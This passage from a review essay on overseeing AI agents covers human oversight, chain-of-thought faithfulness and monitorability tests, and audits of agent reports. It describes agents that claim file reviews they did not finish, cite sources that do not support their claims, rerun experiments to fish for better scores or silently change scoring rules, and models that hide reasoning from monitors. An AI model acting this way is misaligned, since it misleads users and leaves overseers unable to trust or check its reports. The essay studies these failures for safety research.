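Lou and colleagues propose checkpoints at which the agent needs fresh permission, for example before it goes beyond the original task, commits resources irreversibly or delegates work to another system. None of these would have revealed that 200 people were missing, because removing incomplete records was part of the plan the manager had approved. They also propose that the agent's display show its intermediate goals, trade-offs and reasons for changing a plan, which fits this case better. If the request for approval had shown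 that cleaning would remove 40% of the people who enrolled, the manager would probably have asked who they were.

### How strong is the argument?

Lou and colleagues' commentary covers one person working with one agent and presents no new data. Their evidence that early outputs anchor people comes from research on algorithmic advice, and anchoring may work differently in a long project with an agent. They also say that interaction can bring a person and an agent closer together or drive them apart, but they don't say when each will happen. That makes their theory hard to refute, but their argument implies at least three predictions that experiments could test.

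Researchers could plant the same flawed choice early in some projects and late in others. If early steps anchor people, participants should find the early flaw less often than the late one, even though they have more time to notice it. More rounds of discussion should also help little. If the stabilising logic holds, more rounds should expose more of the early flaws.

Another experiment could test whether an agent's output distorts people's feedback. Half the participants would write down what a good result requires before seeing any of the agent's work, and the other half after reading its first draft. If Lou and colleagues are right, the first group's corrections would keep the project closer to its original goal.

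Oversight decoupling predicts that people who can accurately describe the state of a task will be little better than others at noticing when researchers change the agent's decision rule halfway through. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 36 people overseeing agents, measured a similar gap. Participants' confidence stayed flat across tasks, while how well they detected defects varied substantially.

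Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams*, studied two research teams and their own work at Microsoft Research, and their findings support only part of the argument. Members of a machine-learning team believed they were pursuing the same objective but had subtly different views of priorities and success, and often didn't notice until the next meeting. They also reported that agents increased the team's output and widened the gap between what the team produced and what any one member understood.

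In the other team, which worked with biological data, an agent asked structured questions one at a time and the members discussed their answers together. Three people gave three different answers to one question, which exposed a disagreement they hadn't known about. Working with an agent can therefore correct misunderstandings, at least when the agent asks questions and people answer them as a group. But much of the discussion that brought the team to agreement was missing from the agent's files.

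Lindley and colleagues also found in their own project that people can depart from a plan while the agent keeps following it. Their agents consulted written goals first, but the team often didn't update those goals when its thinking changed in meetings. The shared workspace held transcripts of 186 meetings, and it was hard to tell what an agent was taking into account. The researchers describe their cases as illustrations and haven't yet tested the framework they built on them.

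### Are human colleagues any different?

Managers can't directly observe a colleague's reasoning any more than they can an agent's. Organisations constantly accept work that they can only partly check, and they manage the risk by auditing it, checking samples and making someone liable for mistakes. If these methods are good enough for an accountant's work, they might also be good enough for an agent's.

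Lou and colleagues reply that shared norms and accountability constrain people in ways that they don't constrain agents, because coworkers negotiate their roles and intentions through social cues, and institutions hold them responsible. They don't develop this argument, which is more convincing for some of these safeguards than for others.

Liability can't deter an agent, but it can give the company that sells or uses one a reason to check the agent's work. The harder problem is deciding who was at fault. Lou and colleagues note that the user's instructions, the goals built into the agent and later updates may together produce a bad outcome.

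Checking a sample of the work is enough for both people and agents, as long as the unchecked files resemble the checked ones. An accountant who handled last month's files well will probably handle this month's well too, but an update can change an agent overnight. An agent may also repeat the same mistake throughout its work. Ten analysts might treat incomplete records in several ways, and their disagreement would show that there was a choice to make, but ten copies of the same agent could all delete them. But having an agent repeat an analysis under different assumptions is much easier than asking a colleague to do so.

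Norms matter most for problems that nobody thought to check. A conscientious analyst who excluded 200 of 500 people would mention it without being asked. Developers can train or instruct an agent to do the same, so this difference between people and agents isn't fixed. But the manager would still need a way to know whether the agent reliably does so.

### When the overseer gets worse

Audits and samples also need capable reviewers. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that working with agents erodes the abilities reviewers need. Agents ask for approval so often that people stop paying attention to what they approve. People who only watch lose track of the situation, and people who no longer do the work themselves lose the skill to judge it.

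This differs from drift, which can mislead even an alert and skilled manager. Mitchell and colleagues describe an overseer who gets worse even if the quality of the agent's work stays the same. A break may restore a tired manager's attention, but it doesn't bring back the 200 missing people. Handing the review to a newcomer might help with both problems, since they would be rested and wouldn't have spent three weeks taking the 60% for granted, but they would know less about the project.

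Both papers describe a feedback loop. In Lou and colleagues' version, the agent's output shapes a person's feedback within a project. Mitchell and colleagues worry about a loop in the training of future systems. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success, a tired reviewer's quick approval rewards the agent for confident summaries and oversimplified plans. Later versions may then produce more of them, which makes careful review even less likely. Mitchell and colleagues present their loop as a possibility, not a measured effect.

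Their evidence that oversight skills decline comes from research on earlier automation, studies of AI use and developers' accounts of their own work. They also cite initial evidence that people who wrote essays with a language model had reduced brain connectivity, but brain connectivity is far from a direct measure of how well someone supervises an agent.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user is expected to authorise, often while a long plan is under way. This difference is a good reason to expect that people will find it harder to adapt to agents, but it doesn't show that they won't.

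### The operator in the control room

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) raised this worry about industrial plants in which a computer controlled the process and human operators watched for faults. Engineers automated the plants because they considered operators unreliable, then left them with the tasks that couldn't be automated. These included taking over when something went wrong, which takes more skill than routine control.

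Operators lost that skill through lack of practice, and they also lost their sense of the current state of the plant. Before automation, some came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to take over suddenly has no time for this. Watching was also hard, because even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Making operators keep a log didn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

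Bainbridge also argued that monitoring a computer's decisions can be "an impossible task". If the computer makes decisions faster and with more information than a person can, the operator can't check in real time that it is following its rules, and can judge only whether its decisions seem acceptable. But if the engineers installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, the operator has no good basis for that judgement either.

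She also described something similar to drift. An automatic controller can compensate for a developing fault, so that the readings look normal until the fault is beyond control. But a plant has physical readings and target values, and engineers can compare the computer's decisions with its written rules afterwards. An agent's report on a training course may have no target value, and there may be no written rule for handling incomplete records.

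One remedy Mitchell and colleagues suggest is planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether reviewers catch them. Bainbridge considered a similar idea for keeping operators alert, but warned against artificially raising the computer's failure rate because operators would stop trusting the system. Telling reviewers that some errors are planted might reduce this risk, though it could also make them more careful than usual, and the test would then overstate how many errors they normally catch.

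Her own recommendation was more demanding. If people must monitor the details of a computer's decisions, the computer should use methods, criteria and a speed that they can follow, even when this is less efficient. For the charity, this might mean an agent that stops after cleaning the data, lists the people it removed and waits for an answer. The charity would then save less time than it had hoped.

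## Tests on models: does written reasoning match the computation?

Bainbridge wanted computers to reach decisions by methods that people could follow. A reasoning trace in ordinary language could meet this aim with little extra effort if the written steps were the ones that produced the answer. They may not be, and researchers have developed several ways to test whether they are.

### How a trace can help the model without explaining the answer

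A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) compares this to solving a problem on a whiteboard while losing your memory every ten seconds. In each interval you can read the board and add one word. You would write whatever you needed to carry on, perhaps a half-finished result or a private abbreviation, and someone else could easily misunderstand it.

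They also use the Catalan numbers, which begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, as an example. A program can compute each number from the earlier ones, so it needs the first five to reach 42, but the list doesn't reveal the formula. Another program could add 10 to every number it writes down and subtract 10 whenever it reads one back. Its notes would be 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, and it would still arrive at 42.

Levy and colleagues conclude that traces are not faithful explanations. Their examples prove only that a trace can lead to a right answer without being a faithful explanation. Experiments would have to measure how often this happens in practice.

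### Four properties that are easy to confuse

Li and colleagues distinguish four properties that people tend to confuse. Suppose an agent recommends a supplier after reading an email in which the company's director praises that supplier.

| Property | Question in this case | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Can the buyer read the agent's reasoning? | Access to a trace |
| Faithfulness | Does the trace reflect how the email affected the choice? | Experiments on the activations |
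| Monitorability | Can a given monitor tell that the email swayed the choice? | Accuracy on new cases, compared with a simple baseline |
| Localisability | Can researchers find a small part of the network that carries the email's influence? | A change to that part alters the choice predictably |

A visible trace may leave out the email. If the trace mentions it, a monitor can flag the influence, even if the email affected the choice differently from how the trace describes. A monitor might also detect the influence without the trace, by noticing that the agent always picks suppliers the director likes.

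Researchers often skip these distinctions. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimated that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chain of thought treated it as a way to interpret the model. Li and colleagues reply that a readable step-by-step rationale establishes only visibility.

### Planting a hint

Turpin and colleagues (2023) introduced the best-known test of faithfulness, and Chen and colleagues (2025) applied it to newer models that reason at length. The researchers ask a model the same question twice, once with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint.

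These early tests put the hint in the user's message, but an agent gets much of its information from tools. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, tested 15 models on questions of opinion, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. Each prompt contained a cue about the user's leanings, either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. The cue was either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer those leanings.

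The researchers checked whether the trace recorded a decision to tailor the answer to the cue, not just whether it mentioned the cue. If *f* is the share of answers that follow the preference, and *v* is the share of those whose traces record the decision, then the share of all answers that follow the preference without recording the decision is *f*(1 − *v*). For example, if half the answers follow the preference and 60% of their traces record the decision, 20% of all answers follow it without recording the decision.

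All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the cue came through a tool than when it came in a user message, even though the wording was identical. The difference ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. All of them also recorded it less often when they had to infer the preference. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap between user messages and tools by at most 7 points.

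This is a problem for anyone who reads an agent's trace to learn which of its sources mattered. But Gema and colleagues wrote the tool call themselves and had the models continue from there, so the models didn't choose what to look up. The tests also used only one call, and a real task would involve many.

The percentages also depend on the scoring. Gema and colleagues used two AI judges, and one found more recorded decisions than the other in every model, although the main pattern held with both. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied three scoring methods to the same 10,276 traces. Young objects to single figures such as "DeepSeek-R1 acknowledges hints 39% of the time" because they imply that faithfulness is an objective property of a model. Comparisons within one study that use the same scoring method are therefore more informative than a percentage on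 its own.

A trace that doesn't mention the hint may also be incomplete rather than false. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2026) found that for some models, at least half of the traces that failed the hint test passed another faithfulness test. When they let models try repeatedly, the chance that at least one trace mentioned the hint rose as high as 90% in some settings.

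That second result is less reassuring for someone who reads only one trace. If a model has a 20% chance of mentioning the hint in each trace, ten independent attempts will produce at least one mention 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰), but someone who reads a single trace will find no mention 80% of the time.

### Altering the steps

Another kind of test changes the trace and checks whether the answer changes too. Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut traces short, reworded them and inserted mistakes. If the answer stays the same whatever happens to the trace, the model probably didn't need the written reasoning. More recently, Ye, Loffgren and colleagues corrupted one step at a time and measured how far the model's confidence in its answer fell (*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*).

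The results are hard to interpret whether or not the final answer changes. In the program that adds 10 to its notes, changing 24 to 25 would change the final answer, but a reader who took 24 at face value would still misunderstand it. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin et al., 2025) describes models that make an error in their reasoning and then silently correct it. A model that did this with a planted error would give the same answer as before, even if it relied on the rest of the trace.

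Davies and Bearman (2026) argue in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that the tests detect different problems. Planting a hint can reveal that the model wrote its reasoning to justify an answer it had already settled on. Corrupting or removing steps can show that the model needs to write something, but that the words don't describe what it computes. Rewording the reasoning can show that its exact wording carries information readers can't see. No single test detects all three problems, so they recommend a set of tests.

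Several studies have asked whether such tests measure faithfulness. Bentham and colleagues (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, corrected one measure for models' bias towards certain answer options. The corrected scores closely tracked the models' accuracy (R² = 0.74), so the measure may have reflected how capable a model was.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) compared two models, one of which was known to mention hints more often and was therefore presumed more faithful. Removing the trace shifted that model's answers less than the other's, when it should have shifted them more. Other measures ranked the models in the expected order. This check assumes that mentioning hints is a good measure of faithfulness, which Zaman and Srivastava dispute.

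*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) compared automatic scores with human labels and found that detection based on the scores fails when models are wrong, which is when readers most need a warning. But the people who label traces can't see the computation either. They can recognise reasoning that doesn't lead to the stated answer, but would struggle to spot a coherent account that is untrue.

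### An impossible flaw that the judges accepted

Researchers can also examine a model's activations directly with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from them. In the first of their two case studies, Li and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-14B whether each of 200 pieces of code had a security flaw. They then fed the model its own traces and trained probes to recognise whether a trace contained steps such as identifying a flaw or following data through the program.

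The probes scored between 0.84 and 0.98, where guessing would score 0.5. But a classifier given only the text did about as well. The model's input during probing included the traces, so the probes may have detected the words in that input rather than the process that had produced the model's verdict.

To get stronger evidence, Li and colleagues suppressed the activity pattern that the flaw-identification probe had found and had the model answer again. Its verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they suppressed random patterns, a result that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The flaw-identification step disappeared from 13 of the 27 traces that had contained it, which narrowly met the threshold. This is modest evidence that the written step was related to the answer.

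The researchers then tested whether three OpenAI models, acting as monitors, could judge the same analyses. They gave these judges the code, the trace, the model's answer and the reference answer. The judges rated each analysis as correct, partially correct or incorrect. Their majority verdict matched the human label 42% of the time, while calling every analysis correct would have matched it 53% of the time.

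The AI judges mostly erred by accepting incorrect analyses. Of the 34 incorrect analyses written by three models, they recognised only 4 as incorrect. When Li and colleagues made them quote evidence from the code, the judges accepted almost no analyses. People found the task difficult too, though less so. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, two human reviewers scored 0.56 with each other, while the AI judges scored about 0.15 with either of them.

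One of the analyses the judges unanimously accepted described a flaw that can't exist. In the programming language C, a null character marks the end of a piece of text. According to DeepSeek-14B's analysis, a null character in the middle of a text would make the program reserve too little memory for two copies, because the function that measures the text stops there. But the functions that copy the text stop there too. If the text is AB, a null character and then CD, the program counts two characters and reserves five places. It then copies AB twice and adds a null character, filling the five places exactly.

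The judges had the reference answer but weren't competent enough to use it, so an unfaithful trace can't explain their failure. A developer who blamed the trace might spend months making it longer or more explicit when the problem was the monitor.

Li and colleagues expect newer models such as GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5 to be better monitors. Agreement with human experts can't show that a monitor is better than the experts, so researchers would need another way to check its judgments, such as running the supposed attack to see whether it works.

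### A monitor that didn't need the trace

The monitor succeeded in the other case study. Li and colleagues added to factual questions a statement that an expert favoured a wrong answer. DeepSeek-14B, for instance, had correctly answered that a text by Pope Urban II concerned pilgrimages, but switched to the reconstruction of trade routes when the question included a Stanford professor's endorsement of that option.

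The monitor, another OpenAI model, saw the question, the trace, the final answer and the correct answer. It correctly classified all 22 test cases, half of which were swayed by the expert. But Li and colleagues point out that it could have done this without reading the trace, because the final answer was wrong in every swayed case and right in all the others.

They then looked for the place in the network where the expert's opinion took effect. They recorded activations while the model answered a question without the hint, and copied some of them into a run with the hint. If one spot carried the influence, copying its activations should have restored the right answer in swayed cases more than in the others. Seven such tests found no such spot. The influence may be spread across the network, or the methods may be too weak to find it.

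Most of the traces (73%) mentioned the expert, but this doesn't show that the expert's opinion affected the answers in the way the traces described. Li and colleagues imagine a university that wants to check a tutoring system for deference to authority. Their results would justify using the monitor to flag answers swayed by an expert's opinion in similar cases, but not showing students the traces as an account of how the system reached its answers.

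This is a fairly easy way to separate monitorability from faithfulness, since the trace added nothing to what the answer already showed. A harder test would use a task in which the trace helps the monitor but is unfaithful.

### Does oversight need faithful traces?

A security team can notice that a model is planning to delete a database without a complete account of the model's computation. Emmons and colleagues (2025) similarly argued that monitorability is the key property when monitoring a model as it works. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, likewise treats written reasoning as a scratchpad for memory and planning. It suggests studying how the model uses the scratchpad instead of expecting a full narrative.

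There is a theoretical reason to expect such scratchpads to be informative on hard problems. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, explain that a model can do only a fixed amount of sequential work for each token it produces. A search may take any number of steps, depending on what it turns up, so to search reliably the model has to write down partial results and build on them.

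METR (2025) describes an experiment in which Emmons and colleagues tested this. Two Gemini models had to answer difficult science questions while concealing their reasoning from a monitor, and neither could do so without a significant loss of accuracy. This result doesn't rule out a private code like the one in the Catalan example, but it suggests that those models couldn't readily use one on demand.

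Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Monitorability*, developed three kinds of test that other researchers now use widely:

- **Intervention:** the researchers add something such as a hint, and the monitor has to tell whether it influenced the answer.
- **Process:** the problem has only a few valid solutions, and the monitor has to tell which steps the model took.
- **Outcome property:** the monitor has to predict something about the result, such as whether a coding agent cheated on its tests.

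They found that monitors do better with the reasoning than with actions alone, and that longer traces are generally easier to monitor.

Scoring the intervention tests has to account for the fact that the model would sometimes have given the same answer without the hint. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) corrects for this. Suppose a model solves a problem 30% of the time without a hint and 90% of the time with it. At least 60 of every 90 successes with the hint are then due to it, so a monitor that attributes two thirds of those successes to the hint gets a perfect score. A monitor that picked two thirds of them at random would get the same score, so a good metric also has to count false alarms, as OpenAI's does.

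Mayne, Kang and colleagues measured how well an observer could predict a model's behaviour on related questions, with and without the model's explanation of its first answer. The explanations were imperfect, but they consistently helped the observer predict the model's behaviour.

The case for putting monitorability first is convincing when people know what they are looking for, though weaker when they want reasons. A monitor could detect that the charity's agent removed 200 people from its data, but a manager who asks why needs a faithful answer. The theoretical argument also covers only problems that a model can't solve without writing out its reasoning, and there are fewer of these as models improve.

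### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". OpenAI used the tests by Guan and colleagues, with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as the monitor. The monitor saw only Astra's reasoning, only its actions and final answers, or everything. Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol when the monitor saw only the reasoning or saw everything, but easier when it saw only the actions and final answers.

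Most of the decline came from shorter traces, which often omitted or weakened the evidence the monitor needed. Some were empty or nearly empty. When OpenAI compared longer traces of equal length, much, but not all, of the difference disappeared. In one test on health questions, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, while the reasons in its traces looked independent of that opinion. But its final answers in the same test acknowledged the opinion more often than its predecessor's did.

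OpenAI links the decline to two abilities. First, Astra can do much more without writing any reasoning. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task it can manage this way may have grown about tenfold. Second, Astra has more control over what it writes. OpenAI measures this with harmless instructions about the form of the trace, such as using only lowercase letters. Among traces of similar length, Astra followed these instructions 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking.

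Before Astra, OpenAI had judged that such control was unlikely to pose a major risk to monitoring at the time. It still doesn't know why control increased so much, but it is fairly confident that it didn't directly reward or penalise the content of traces to any significant degree during training. Greater control doesn't always go with lower monitorability. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared the two across 12 models and found that the relationship depended on the instructions and monitoring tests used.

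OpenAI cautions that its most worrying results come from tests in which it told Astra to evade monitoring. In other tests, Astra respected safety restrictions more often than its predecessor. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra can hide the reasoning for a complex task inside unrelated text. In one set of sabotage tests, a sensitive monitor that had access to both actions and reasoning detected almost all of the sabotage.

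The launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, goes further and bases the whole finding on "tests that explicitly asked it to evade monitoring". This understates the problem, because the system card also reports lower monitorability in tests that didn't ask for evasion. Those results matter more to ordinary users, who are unlikely to tell an agent to hide its reasoning but may well receive a trace too short to be useful.

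The news site The Information reported that Astra uses a "looped" architecture, in which the model does more of its work internally before writing each token. Davies and Bearman say that OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. Hashim (2026) notes in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, didn't deny it. Pachocki said that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, which would mean that Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning.

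In *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* (Kahn, 2026), several experts said they were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further. OpenAI is quite confident that architectural changes don't explain Astra's greater control over its traces. An unusual architecture also doesn't necessarily make a model harder to monitor. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) found that a model with a different design from Google's ordinary Gemma was about as easy to monitor as Gemma, although its traces were shorter.

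According to Davies and Bearman, other developers report milder versions of the same trend. Google DeepMind describes monitoring Gemini 4 Argon as "more challenging compared to past models", but considers the model's reasoning legible and informative. After accounting for length, it found that the model had no more control over its reasoning traces than Gemini 3.1 Pro. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 has slightly more control than Claude Mythos Preview. Its audits consistently find some unfaithful reasoning, though less in its more powerful models. The companies use different tests, so readers can't tell from these reports whose models are easiest to monitor.

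### Five conditions for monitoring to work

Davies and Bearman propose that developers regularly publish comparable measurements. They describe monitoring as a chain of five conditions and suggest something to disclose for each.

| Condition | What developers would disclose |
|---|---|
| The trace exists, and the model needs it for complex reasoning | Raw traces and details of the architecture, for qualified outsiders |
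| People can read it | A score from 0 to 4 for how easily a person can follow it |
| It is faithful | Results from several kinds of faithfulness test |
| The monitor catches harmful behaviour | The share of harmful behaviour that it misses |
| The trace adds something to the actions | The monitor's results with and without the trace |

In Li and colleagues' first case study, the AI judges did not meet the fourth condition. The monitor in the second case study would not meet the fifth, because the final answers were enough. The third condition is more debatable, because a trace that leaves out half of what influenced the model could still reveal a harmful plan. Faithfulness may therefore be better treated as a matter of degree.

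Davies and Bearman reviewed what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published by mid-October 2026. None of the three companies covered all five conditions, but at least one had reported on each condition, so full disclosure looks feasible. Most of the results come from the developers' own tests, which outsiders can't repeat without the raw traces.

Publishing such results may not be enough to protect monitorability. In July 2025 about forty researchers, including some from all three companies, called on developers to report their models' monitorability and consider it when deciding whether to release them (TNW, 2026). OpenAI published its results for Astra and drew heavy criticism, but released the model anyway. Davies and Bearman take this as a sign that reputational pressure alone may be too weak.

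### Putting activations into words

If traces become less informative, developers will need other ways to see what a model is doing. OpenAI mentions monitoring activations as one possibility. A probe can partly do this, but it detects only what researchers trained it to detect, such as whether a trace identifies a security flaw.

A more flexible tool is a language model that receives another model's activations as input and describes them in words. An investigator could ask it an open question, such as what the agent considered when it chose a supplier. But the reply is also generated text, and it can be fluent and wrong for the same reasons as a trace. The tool may fill gaps with plausible details.

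Researchers can test such a tool on models in which they have planted a known fact or goal, but a tool that works there may still fail on a model whose contents nobody knows. They also need to compare it with a system given only the text, because a text classifier matched the seemingly impressive results of Li and colleagues' probes. If the tool reports that the director's email influenced the choice of supplier, it may only have detected that the agent had read the email. To find out whether the email mattered, researchers would have to suppress the relevant activations and see whether the agent still recommends the same supplier.

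## Tests on models: do an agent's summaries, sources and reports match what it did?

An agent's tool calls show whether it opened the director's email, though not whether the email swayed its choice of supplier. Much of an agent's report can likewise be checked against a record, including which files it read, what a cited paper found and how it calculated a score. The difficulty is that checking takes effort and people have to know where to look.

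| Reporting error | Example | Where it shows |
|---|---|---|
| A step reported but not done | The agent lists a file it never opened among those it reviewed | The tool calls |
| An estimate reported as a finding | A guessed ticket price appears in a sum like a copied one | The page the agent read |
| A source that doesn't support its sentence | A medical claim cites a real paper about something else | The cited paper |
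| A silent change of method | The agent changes what counts as a correct answer | The code, compared with the instructions |
| An omission | The agent runs an experiment ten times and reports the best run | The list of all runs |

Omissions are especially easy to miss because they leave the reader no sentence to check.

### Files that agents said they had read

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models five file-review jobs, such as checking a billing service for security problems or vetting a collection of mathematical proofs. The files were short enough for every model to take in at once. The agents were told to report how they had scoped their review, and nothing in the instructions gave them a reason to hide anything.

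The researchers then compared the reports with the tool calls. They counted a file as covered if the agent had seen a single line that appeared in no other file. Even by this lenient standard, agents missed at least one file in 774 of 1,140 runs (68%). They claimed a complete review in 409 of those runs, didn't mention the gap in 213, and admitted it in only 152. The share of incomplete reviews with a misleading report, meaning one that claimed completeness or didn't mention the gap, ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

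Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects that Smyth and colleagues had planted in the files, compared with 32% for agents that covered every file. Agents that admitted to an incomplete review missed even more (77%), but their readers knew that the review had gaps. Making agents share the work with subagents improved coverage, but 83% to 100% of the reviews that remained incomplete were still misleading, depending on the model.

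These rates don't apply to agents' work in general. Smyth and colleagues made the jobs demanding, partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. A short program can do the check by comparing the files an agent reports reading with the files it opened, but it can't show that the agent read them properly. In 18% of the runs where the agent opened every file, it saw less than half of the lines.

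A report can also match the results an agent's tools returned and still be wrong, because the results themselves are wrong, and comparing the two won't reveal the error. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) altered the results that tools returned to 14 models. When web search results contained a plausible wrong answer, the models repeated it 68% of the time on average. All 14 could say without searching that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several named Albert II after reading the altered results. Some models questioned a false result in their reasoning and mentioned the right answer, but they rarely warned the user.

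### Citations that exist but don't support the claim

Deep research agents search the web and write long reports with citations, but some of the links they cite are made up. *ReportBench* (2025) describes a report by Gemini 2.5 Pro that cited an invented link for a claim about counting bus passengers from video. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that commercial systems fabricated 3% to 13% of the web addresses they cited.

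Software can check whether a link works, but someone has to read the source to learn whether it supports the claim. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) tested both in answers to biomedical research questions. Almost every citation led to a real paper, but 15.9% of 4,649 real citations didn't support the claim attached to them. At that rate, a report with 40 real citations would contain about six that don't support their claims.

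The 15.9% could be too high or too low. An AI judge read only the title and abstract of each paper, so it may have rejected some citations that the full text supports. DeepSeek-V4 also supplied a large part of the sample. Giving each model equal weight raises the rate to about 30%, though one model with an especially high rate inflates that average. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* cites an earlier benchmark of 100 PhD-level research tasks, in which the share of citations that supported their claims ranged from 78% for OpenAI Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. These audits used different questions and judges, so they don't show whether citations have become better or worse.

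Many deep research systems consist of several agents that pass information along. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and Wang (2026) compared each agent's output with its input to find where errors began. In a system called AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in final reports originated with the orchestrator, the agent that coordinates the others. About 31% of those were hallucinations, and the rest were citation mistakes. Almost every agent made many mistakes, except those that summarised a single document. A reader with little time may therefore do better to check sentences that combine several sources than sentences that summarise one.

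### Research reports that overstate their results

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, asked two models to invent a method for training language models. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) compares the results with a recent human method that the models had never seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for its slower training, and Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

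Both models' write-ups suggested otherwise. When progress stalled, the agents repeated nearly identical training runs, which made a good score by chance more likely. Suppose a useless method scores 50 on average, with a standard deviation of one point between runs. The best of ten runs will then average about 51.5, and an agent that reports only that run will show a gain of about 1.5 points that is just noise. Fable 5 wrote while working that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing and only for some measures, and Sol's write-up didn't mention them.

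Both write-ups also described their methods in detail without making clear that the methods did little or resembled existing work. Owen and Bye say that this wasn't directly untrue. A reader could have checked each sentence, confirmed most of them and still come away with the wrong impression. Owen and Bye aren't sure whether the agents were cheating, confused or incoherent, but in practice researchers had to check everything.

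In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions of two unpublished papers, six days for each and $3,000 to spend on running the model. The researchers who wrote those papers then reviewed the agents' papers as if they were conference submissions. They scored them 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both, although the agents had completed all the engineering without help. A complete record of the agents' work wouldn't have solved this problem.

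The agents tested their hypotheses on small datasets that they had made up or picked by hand, then presented the negative results as substantive findings. An experiment too small to detect an effect can't show that there is none. AI reviewers pointed out many of these problems while the agents were still working, and never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds of review. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of fixing the problems.

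The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Two papers are also a small sample, although repeating one experiment with another model produced nearly all the same failures. A larger study had similar results. Researchers found integrity defects in 114 of 135 AI-generated papers, and none of the papers met all the criteria that scientists had set, according to EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers*.

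### A score that keeps its name and changes its meaning

An agent that changes its method without saying so can mislead people even when it reports every number correctly. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to score answers by exact match but uses semantic similarity instead. Exact match accepts only answers identical to the reference answer, while semantic similarity also accepts answers that software rates as close enough in meaning.

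Suppose a model answers five questions, and the similarity software is fairly generous.

| Reference answer | Model's answer | Exact match | Semantic similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 1969 | Right | Right |
| carbon dioxide | CO2 | Wrong | Right |
| It raises blood pressure | It lowers blood pressure | Wrong | Right |
| The Treaty of Rome | The Treaty of Paris | Wrong | Right |
| Uruguay | A river delta | Wrong | Wrong |
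| **Accuracy** | | **20%** | **80%** |

The agent reports an accuracy of 80%. The calculation is correct, but the agent changed the scoring rule. Last month's model scored 40% by exact match, and the new model would score 20% by that rule, so it seems twice as good when it is actually half as good. The agent had some reason for the change, because exact match unfairly rejects "CO2". A person would probably accept two of the five answers, so neither rule gives the right figure. The agent should have let the user choose the rule, or at least told them that it had changed.

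Ordinary software tests could easily miss the change. Tests that check that identical answers count as right and unrelated answers count as wrong pass under either rule. To catch the change, a test must include an answer on which the two rules disagree, such as "CO2".

### How AgentMonBench works

Sun and colleagues built AgentMonBench to measure how well AI monitors detect decisions that a user should know about. The benchmark covers software engineering and has three parts of 100 cases each.

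**SpecGAP** tests whether a monitor, given code and an incomplete specification, can find the important behaviour that the specification leaves out. The researchers deleted four or five important requirements from most of the specifications, 484 in all, and left the code unchanged. A deleted requirement might be a rule for scoring unanswered questions, which can determine which of two models ranks higher.

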